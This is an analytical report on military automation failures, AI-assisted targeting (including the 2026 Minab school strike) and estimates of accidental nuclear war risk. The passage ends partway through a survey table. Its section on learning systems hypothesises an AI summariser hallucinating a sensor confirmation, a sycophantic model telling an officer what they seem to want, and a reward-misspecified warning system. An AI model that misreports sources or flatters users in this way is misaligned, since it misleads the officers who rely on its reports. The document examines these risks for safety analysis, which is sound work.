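On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system, which connects its radars to its weapons, had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian signal. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The inquiry attributed these errors to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The equipment made the mistake easier because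 the captain's large screens did not show altitude, so he had to rely on what people called out.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their software misidentified them as missiles and the crews believed it. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Britain's inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the battery had not received the signal that should have identified it as friendly. The operators thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and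 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

An Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected the United States to retaliate. Iran's investigators said the unit had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, which put its bearings off by 107 degrees. As a result, the airliner seemed to be approaching from another direction when it was climbing away from the airport. The operator could not get a message through to the command centre and fired without permission. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but thought Iran's explanation left out too much.

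None of these systems learned from data. The errors came from a bad classification rule, a badly aligned radar and, on the *Vincennes*, a crew that misread accurate data. More accurate software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved Iran Air 655 unless it had also changed what the crew told the captain.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the closest real test of whether a weapons accident between nuclear powers starts a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) concludes that the missile was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic model that India developed with Russia.

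Pakistani radar picked up the missile at 18:43:43 local time, flying south-west over India at two and a half to three times the speed of sound. It turned north-west, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. Pakistan therefore had six minutes and 46 seconds from detection to impact, about as long as Blair says an American president would have to decide on a launch. The missile damaged some property but hurt nobody.

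Two days after the launch, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), but officials later blamed human error. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, so it had a financial reason to prefer the human error explanation. In August, the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures, according to Janes (2022). A later court filing, reported in Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024), attributed the launch to the missile's combat connectors still being attached to a junction box.

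One of the dismissed officers, Abhinav Sharma, told the court that two colleagues had overridden safety messages on their screen, including a bright red warning about the danger of firing a live weapon. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, quotes the claim. If it is true, the colleagues ignored correct warnings from the software, which is the reverse of automation bias. But Sharma was trying to overturn his own dismissal, so he had good reason to blame others.

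India knew that the launch was an accident but may not have known at once where the missile had gone. According to Rediff (2022), its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, but he did not say how much later. Pakistani officials said that India did not use the military hotline. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* notes that a 1991 agreement obliges each country to tell the other about accidental airspace violations without delay.

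Pakistan detected the missile but did not know its purpose, and may have been wrong about part of the missile's path. Its military first detected the missile near Sirsa and thought it had been heading for an Indian firing range. Indian officials later said that the launch site was near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa, and disputed that the missile had been heading for the range.

Pakistan prepared for a possible attack, reportedly suspending military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and keeping frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. USIP, a peace institute founded by the US Congress, cites reports that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike. War on the Rocks adds that, in these accounts, Pakistan dropped the idea after finding no meaningful damage at the crash site. By the next day, the military's spokesman was calling the missile "certainly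 unarmed". He did not accuse India of firing it intentionally, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*.

According to Scientific American, the accident was less dangerous than it might have been because the missile had no warhead, the two countries were at peace, and the BrahMos is apparently not designed to carry nuclear weapons. Pakistan also risked little by inspecting the wreckage before deciding how to respond, because one conventional missile did not threaten its ability to strike back. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces within minutes would not have time for such an inspection.

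The missile's point of impact was a matter of luck, and it could have hit a crowded building or one of several airliners flying close to its path. In 2023 the Indian government's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). The lawyer was defending the dismissals and had reason to stress how serious the mistake was, but Pakistan's preparations make the statement believable.

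An accidental launch would have been more dangerous during a crisis. In 2019, after Pakistan shot down and captured an Indian pilot, India reportedly threatened a missile attack unless Pakistan returned him unharmed. A stray missile that week would have looked like India carrying out its threat. In May 2025 the two countries fired missiles at each other for several days, and an accidental one would have been hard to tell from the rest.

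The peaceful outcome in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen next time. The Federation of American Scientists knows of one earlier case, a Soviet missile that went off course and landed in China in 1986. Even if every such accident had a 50 per cent chance of starting a war, there would be a one in four chance that two in a row ended peacefully.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

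All the errors described above involved rule-based systems or people. Militaries began using machine-learning systems to choose targets on a large scale only in the 2020s, and much less is publicly known about these systems' mistakes.

The fullest account of Israel's systems in Gaza comes from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said in 2024 that a system called Lavender had rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The officers said that a check of a sample had found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and that some of them spent only 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described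 Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the sample was typical, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. That is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and some checks may have caught mistakes. It would also exclude most of the civilians the officers described. They said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and those deaths would result from a human decision even if the software had identified the militant correctly. Neither the officers in their accounts nor the army in its replies linked a particular strike to a wrong output from Lavender or the Gospel.

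### The school at Minab

The deadliest known error connected with AI-assisted targeting happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian authorities put the total at 168. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces their early breakdown, which said at least 110 children were killed but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120.

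The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told journalists that American records still classified the site as military. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

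After this mistake, planners entered the site, with its outdated label, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders choose and manage targets. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site. The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

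The officials' account resembles an error of omission, a form of automation bias, but it does not establish that Maven malfunctioned. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes, the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision. It is also not publicly known whether Maven's AI ranked the school higher than a human planner would have, or whether it examined any recent images of the site.

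The wrong label could have led to the same strike without AI, but the software clearly sped up targeting. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Jungherr and colleagues note that press reports credited AI-enabled target selection with making such numbers possible. The software was not the only cause of the rush, because political leaders had demanded that speed.

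The Pentagon's specialists in reducing civilian harm also did not review the Minab site. The Pentagon had set up teams of these specialists after an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, but by 2026 it had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one. If each review took an hour, one person would have needed 25 working weeks to review 1,000 targets. The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school, although murals, signs and a playground made it easy to recognise.

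A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission blamed the United States for failing to update its databases and to confirm that the building was a military target. The article does not mention AI. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a guidance fault. The mission condemned a second strike the same day, on a sports complex in Lamerd, because it considered the weapon too imprecise for the area. The United States denies carrying out that strike, and neither article connects it with AI.

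Nearly everything known about Maven's role comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon has said its investigation is still under way, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

Known accidents with autonomous boats have been much smaller. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one unmanned boat had hit another during a US Navy test off California. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Nobody died. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error.

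### How many died, and whether war followed

| Error | Deaths | Situation at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | American and Iranian vessels were exchanging fire | Iran sued; the United States later paid compensation |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | War | The war ended within days |
| Patriot and allied aircraft, 2003 | 3 | War, with the victims on the same side | The alliance continued |
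| Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | Crisis between Iran and the United States | Iran admitted the error after three days; nobody retaliated |
| Indian missile, 2022 | 0 | Peace between rivals | Pakistan went on alert and protested |
| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | First day of a war | The war continued |

In these cases, a single error killed between 0 and 290 people, depending mostly on what the weapon hit. The average would be a poor estimate of the deaths from a typical error, because these cases are famous and armed forces seldom publish minor ones.

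None of these errors started a war, but few of them could have. At Dhahran, over Iraq and at Minab, the fighting had already begun. Iran shot down Flight 752 during a dangerous crisis with the United States, but most of the dead were Iranians and Canadians, so the United States had no loss to avenge. Iran Air 655 was the only case in which one country killed many of a hostile country's civilians while the two were not openly at war. Many Iranians believed the United States had shot it down deliberately, but Iran was exhausted by eight years of war with Iraq, accepted a ceasefire in that war within weeks, and was in no position to fight the United States. No known error of this kind has killed many people in a nuclear-armed rival's territory.

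A single error could kill more people when many weapons share the same software. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread one aircraft, but every Patriot with the old software would have lost its target after running for about 20 hours. A target list has the same weakness if all its users assume that the system will catch outdated records. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told journalists that the function had already caught some anomalies, so the school may not have been the only site with a faulty record.

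## Why complex and learning systems fail

The function Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike is a safeguard on top of other safeguards. Accident researchers have debated since the 1980s how much such additions improve safety and whether they create new dangers.

### Accidents without a single cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow began the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely, with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

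Perrow was concerned with systems that are tightly coupled and whose parts interact in unexpected ways. He called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, however rare they are. A railway line has only the first property, since a train takes a long way to stop but the line's parts interact predictably. A research laboratory may be full of unexpected interactions, but staff can usually deal with a failed experiment later.

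Perrow did not class every disaster as a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed serious management failures for the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion. This distinction makes the theory hard to test, because a critic can often blame a manager for an accident that a supporter would call normal. The theory also gives no accident rate, so eight decades without an accidental nuclear war do not refute it.

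Other researchers looked for organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described American aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. They judged that the crews came close to the Navy's goal of no errors. They attributed this partly to constant retraining and to a rule that let even the most junior sailor on deck halt flight operations without asking anyone, and with no penalty for being wrong.

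This view became known as high-reliability theory. Its supporters think that an organisation can run a hazardous system safely for a long time if it has back-up devices, learns from its mistakes and trains its members to put reliability first.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the supposed counterexamples are not tightly coupled. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. Air traffic controllers, another common example, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Officers at a missile warning centre cannot delay an incoming warhead while they check the data.

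Carrier crews also practise the real task every day, while warning officers can rehearse a nuclear attack only in simulation. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to the crew rise.

### Sagan's test of both theories

Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*, and summarised the findings in a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He thinks nuclear command systems have both of Perrow's properties, because they are unavoidably complex and their designers coupled them tightly to allow prompt retaliation. He regards the United States as a hard test for the pessimistic theory, since its armed forces were highly professional and under firm civilian control.

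Some of the strongest evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then fired the tenth over the Pacific in a test it had scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. In Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without higher approval. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders.

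On 28 October, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned that the report was false only when no explosion followed. A radar operator had inserted a tape that simulated an attack.

Sagan found that the armed forces did not change the procedures behind these incidents. A simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979 supports this finding. He blames part of the failure to learn on office politics. Leaders would rather dismiss an operator than admit that a procedure is dangerous, so operators have good reason not to report their mistakes.

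Sagan's overall verdict was less bleak than this evidence suggests. He writes, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the armed forces controlled nuclear weapons less successfully than people knew at the time, but more successfully than anyone should have expected. High-reliability theory has trouble explaining the near misses, and normal accident theory cannot explain why none of them became a catastrophe.

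### The bomber over Thule

An extra safeguard at the Thule radar base in Greenland could have produced false proof of a nuclear attack. If the radar's signal stopped, commanders would not know whether a line had failed or Soviet missiles had destroyed the base. NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that the crew could see whether the base was still there.

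The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to the force that stayed in the air ready for war. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters imagined that it might crash and one of its bombs explode. If one had exploded, the safeguard would have falsely confirmed an attack.

On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on this mission caught fire after a crew member put foam cushions on a heating vent. It crashed on the sea ice about 12 kilometres from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Perrow used the term "interactive complexity" for unplanned connections like this one between a seat cushion and the American warning system. The government ended the routine flights that year, but Strategic Air Command still planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

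A safety device also caused an accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. Dulac and colleagues describe how a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra precaution, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

These cases do not show that safeguards usually do more harm than good. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) answered a similar argument by Sagan about guards at nuclear plants. Bunn accepted that extra guards can cause problems, but thought this showed only that planners should consider carefully how many to use. The same reasoning applies to early warning, because a second source of data helped officers recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

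Dulac and colleagues add that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered back-ups the only way to improve safety. Engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. For example, an unarmed aircraft could have monitored Thule just as well. Sagan recommends that the United States and Russia keep much smaller nuclear forces, with warheads stored apart from their missiles, which would leave more time to find an error.

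### What changes when software learns

Perrow's theory implies that accidents become more likely when operators understand less of a system. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies this reasoning to AI, whose growing role makes systems harder to understand. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes in more detail what goes wrong. It concentrates on machines such as cars and surgical robots, but the same weaknesses would matter in early-warning systems.

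Engineers normally write a specification for each component, so testers can check whether it does what it should. A learning component has no specification, only the examples used to train it. Suppose a warning system learns from infrared images in which nearly every launch took place at a known missile base. It may treat the location as evidence of a launch and report an attack when a gas pipeline burns beside a missile silo. Without a written rule about location, testers might never think to check for this.

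Learning systems also tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. A system trained before companies began landing used rocket boosters might have no training examples of an engine firing on the way down, and could mistake a returning booster for an incoming missile. The system would be safer if it could detect that the event was new and signal for help, but the National Academies list this ability among those that still need research.

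No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so designers would have to train a warning system on test launches and simulated attacks. The system might learn the simulator's quirks, such as missiles that always launch at regular intervals. It could then miss a real attack that lacked those quirks, and raise a false alarm during an exercise that used the same simulator.

An adversary can search for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. An enemy with a stolen copy of the warning software could try thousands of altered images until one hid a launch. A group that wanted to provoke a war might light fires in a pattern that the software would classify as missiles. A failure rate of one in a million images gives little protection if someone can find an image that causes the failure and use it on purpose.

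Language models can also hallucinate, generating fluent text that is false. A model summarising reports for a warning centre might write that the Greenland radar had confirmed a missile's track when the radar had sent no data. An officer who read only the summary would think two sources had reported the missile when only one had. The National Academies also warn of sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want. An officer who asked whether the data fitted an attack might get a yes only because they seemed to want one.

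The committee judged that large general-purpose models, as of the end of 2024, fell short of safety standards. Models have become much more capable since. They can now handle many unfamiliar problems, so Paul Scharre's remark in January 2025, reported by Breaking Defense, that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" is too sweeping for today's models. But better average performance does not show how often a model will fail in very rare situations.

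### Testing for a very rare failure

A common requirement for safety-critical systems is no more than one error in a billion. The National Academies compare this with an image-recognition program that was right 97 per cent of the time, which made its error rate 30 million times too high. The 97 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper, but even a program that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would make 100,000 times too many errors. The comparison is rough, since one mislabelled picture need not make a whole system fail.

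Even if a system met the requirement, testers would struggle to prove it. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below the value that makes this chance 0.05. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, testers would therefore need three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial a second.

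Operating experience also accumulates slowly. A warning system might examine 1,000 harmless heat sources a day for 20 years without raising a false alarm.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials without a failure | 1,000 × 365 × 20 = 7.3 million |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 3 ÷ 7.3 million = about 1 in 2.4 million |
| Time to examine 2.4 million heat sources | About 6.7 years |

Two decades of perfect service could not rule out a system that raises a false alarm about once every seven years.

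Simulated trials are quicker than real ones, but testing a system on a thousand images of the same forest fire does not amount to a thousand independent trials. Each software update also makes earlier results weaker evidence of how the system will perform, because those trials tested a different version of the program.

### Flaws, gaps and machines that go rogue

The British focus groups favoured "programming flaw" as the explanation. That fits older software, such as the Patriot's at Dhahran, better than it fits a learning system, which can fail because its training examples are misleading even when its code is sound.

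"Incomplete design" describes a problem in both kinds of software. Car engineers already treat it separately from faults. The National Academies describe one safety standard for vehicle parts that develop faults and another for systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. The participant who complained that designers don't think every option through was describing the problem the second standard addresses.

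"Going rogue" can mean malfunctioning or pursuing a wrong objective. A missile battery that fires because of a short circuit has malfunctioned. A wrong objective can arise in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If designers penalised a warning system heavily for missing an attack and hardly at all for a false alarm, it would learn to classify almost anything as an attack, even though nothing in it had malfunctioned.

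Both failures can happen without the machine being hostile to its makers, but they also need different remedies. A back-up can take over from a broken machine, but a back-up trained with the same rewards would have the same wrong objective. Making the system more capable could make matters worse, because it would pursue that objective more effectively.

### When AI can reduce errors

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre, argued that AI should help process warning data because time spent working out what is happening leaves less time for the decision. AI could also catch human mistakes. Iranian operators failed to realign their radar before they shot down Flight 752. A program could have compared the radar's track with the position the airliner was broadcasting and warned them of the mismatch.

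The National Academies recommend making up for the errors of learning components with other safeguards, such as radar that still works when camera-based recognition fails. If two warning systems each err once in 30,000 occasions, and their errors are independent, they will err together about once in 900 million occasions. Testers could then support that figure with 90,000 faultless trials of each system, instead of 2.7 billion of the pair.

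The figure of one in 900 million holds only if the two systems fail independently. A shared fault that appeared once in a million occasions would make joint errors about 900 times as common. Two systems that had learned from the same simulated attacks could easily share such a fault, and 90,000 trials would probably not reveal it. Testers would need about three million faultless trials of the pair to rule out a shared fault that common, and 2.7 billion to support the figure of one in 900 million. Combining sensors therefore works best when designers have good reason to think the sensors fail from different causes, as infrared and radar usually do.

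Software could also report its uncertainty and pass doubtful cases to people. This helps if the reported uncertainty is accurate for unfamiliar events, but the National Academies note that developers cannot check all the necessary assumptions before a system enters service. The people who take over must also be able to do the work themselves, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that operators who rely on automation may lose the skills to intervene.

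Mineiro's extra minutes would reduce the danger only if leaders used them to check the warning. If commanders came to expect faster decisions because the data arrived sooner, the system would be as tightly coupled as before.

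## Estimates of how likely an accidental nuclear war is

A missile warning deserves more trust in a crisis than on a quiet day, and more trust if the system seldom raises false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

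(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

The first bracket is the chance that an attack happens and the system detects it, and the second adds the chance of a false alarm. The table gives the results for a quiet day and for a crisis that raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, before and after engineers cut false alarms tenfold.

| Setting | False alarm on one day in 10,000 | False alarm on one day in 100,000 |
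|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1% | 9% |
| Crisis | 91% | 99% |

When a warning system gives fewer false alarms, each alarm becomes more believable, but some are still false. A president who would launch only if at least 95 per cent sure of an attack would never launch on an alarm from the less reliable system, even in a crisis. With the more reliable system, the same president would launch on every alarm during a crisis, so the risk of a mistaken launch in a 30-day crisis would be about one in 3,300.

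A president who needed to be only 90 per cent sure would launch on a crisis alarm from either system, so the improvement would cut the risk from about one in 330 to one in 3,300. Whether more accurate warning software makes a mistaken launch less likely therefore depends partly on how much more readily leaders act on its alarms.

A sound estimate requires knowing how often false alarms and crises occur and how likely a leader is to act on an alarm. Only false alarms have happened often enough to provide much data.

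### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's records to study a long crisis in which the superpowers were ready to launch on warning. It concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of such crises.

The danger comes from alarms that staff cannot explain in time. On a normal day, staff investigate a signal from one sensor and drop it if nothing confirms it. In a crisis, a signal still unexplained when leaders must decide may count as evidence of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) adapts this idea and assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which longer times are less likely. If staff take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have *w*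 minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*).

For example, suppose 12 alarms occur in a month-long crisis, which is close to the American monthly average for 1977 to 1983. If staff take one minute on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have three minutes to decide, each alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being unresolved at the deadline. The chance that this happens at least once in the 12 alarms is about 46 per cent. If leaders have six minutes, that chance falls to 3 per cent.

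In this model, AI would affect both the time staff take to explain an alarm and the time commanders have to decide. Software that helped staff explain alarms twice as fast would also cut the chance from 46 to 3 per cent. But if commanders then halved the time for a decision because the data arrived sooner, the chance would return to 46 per cent. AI could also increase or reduce the number of alarms.

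The 50 per cent figure is the chance of a severe false alarm during a long crisis, not the chance of a nuclear war. A leader who receives such an alarm may still choose to wait. Barrett and colleagues point out that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen. If one long crisis occurred every 50 years, the figure would imply an average of one severe false alarm during a crisis per century. The figure is also based on launch on warning, whereas Podvig's account of Soviet plans suggests that Moscow would normally have waited for nuclear explosions.

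Wallace was less worried about an intruder seizing a missile silo. Wallace told Peace Magazine that the accidental release of one weapon was remotely possible, but that the system had too many locks for it to become a coordinated attack.

### A fault tree for the United States and Russia

Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers also use fault trees to assess nuclear power plants.

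In one branch of the tree, a second sensor seems to confirm a false alarm, officers refer it to the country's leader, and the leader launches. All three have to happen, so the model multiplies the yearly rate of such alarms by the chance of each decision. Another branch covers crises, in which an unexplained signal from one sensor may be enough. The branches are alternatives, so the model adds their rates.

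NORAD's past practice is a reason to treat crises separately. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two could justify high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence.

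Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range of values, drew from the ranges at random and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. None of the inputs accounts for AI, but AI could affect all of those listed below.

| Input | Range in the model | Basis | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms from one sensor | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977–83 | Better sorting could reduce them; unfamiliar events could cause new ones |
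| Alarms that a second sensor seems to confirm | None or two a year | The same figures | A fault in software that combines the sensors could produce more |
| Chance of a crisis starting | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis, counted as one crisis in 50 years, and lesser alerts | An error in a conventional weapon could start one |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis | Faster military operations could shorten it |
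| Time to decide | Almost none to about 30 minutes | Missile flight times and the speed of detection | Faster analysis could leave more time to check |
| Chance that a leader launches | Any value from 0 to 100%, with low values more likely | No known launch on a false alarm | Automation bias could raise it; better evidence could lower it |

The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year, and the mean was 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If the annual risk stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 0.4 per cent at the low end of that range and 77 per cent at the high end.

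About half of the mean risk came from periods of low tension. In a second version of the model, Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, and the median fell to 0.3 per cent a year. They also included the possibility that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb and one government would mistake it for an attack by the other, but this added little to the risk.

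The chance that a leader launches on a false alarm is one of the inputs that most affect the result, but there is almost no data on it. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusted for cases in which a leader had explicitly considered doing so but did not. With *n* such cases, the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average of one in three. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, and it looks too high if Podvig is right that Boris Yeltsin's briefcase was several steps from a launch order.

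Other choices could make the total too low. The tree leaves out many ways a warning system might fail, and the model treats most inputs as independent. If one AI system both raised the alarm and advised the president, the same fault could cause a false alarm and distort the advice, so multiplying separate probabilities would understate the risk.

Halving the number of serious false alarms in the model cuts the estimated risk by less than half. This resembles the opening calculation but has a different cause. Fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers will dismiss the next one, so the model assigns a higher chance that they will refer it to the leader. The effect does not come from leaders finding rarer alarms more convincing.

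Barrett and colleagues checked their results against history. No mistaken launch occurred in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which is enough to reject, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual risk above 8 per cent. By 2026 the period without one had reached 51 years, which lowers that limit to about 6 per cent. Both limits are far above the median estimate, so the check rules out very little.

### Sixty incidents and no estimate

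In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war. They set out 14 scenarios in two main groups, those in which a state deliberately strikes first and those in which it strikes first in the mistaken belief that it is retaliating. They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war.

They describe each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross before the state attacks. A false alarm can raise one state's inclination while the other sees no reason for tension. AI could raise the inclination by reporting an attack that was not happening, or lower the threshold by persuading leaders that a limited strike would be safe. An AI targeting error could also start a conventional war, which is the first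 step in some of their scenarios.

Baum and colleagues do not give a probability because they think it would require too much guesswork. To estimate one from the 60 incidents, they would have to decide how close each came to war, and historians disagree about that. The chance that at least one of the 60 would lead to nuclear war was about 45 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, but only 0.6 per cent if each had a 0.01 per cent chance.

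Lundgren (2013) estimated in *What Are the Odds?* that the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years had been greater than 50 per cent, or a little over 1 per cent a year if the risk was constant. This total includes international crises and conventional wars that turned nuclear, as well as accidents and misperceptions, so it does not show how much of the danger came from error.

### What experts, forecasters and the public expect

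Another way to estimate the likelihood is to survey people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy, 401 members of the public and 41 "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the study.

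The main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance of three kinds of nuclear explosion, excluding weapons tests, before 2030. An explosion counted as inadvertent if a state attacked because it wrongly thought it was under attack, and as accidental if a weapon exploded without an order from the country's leaders. The table gives the median answers, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

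| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths, by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 1% (0.15–2.3%) | 10% (1–35%) |
| Inadvertent explosion, before 2030 | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) | – |
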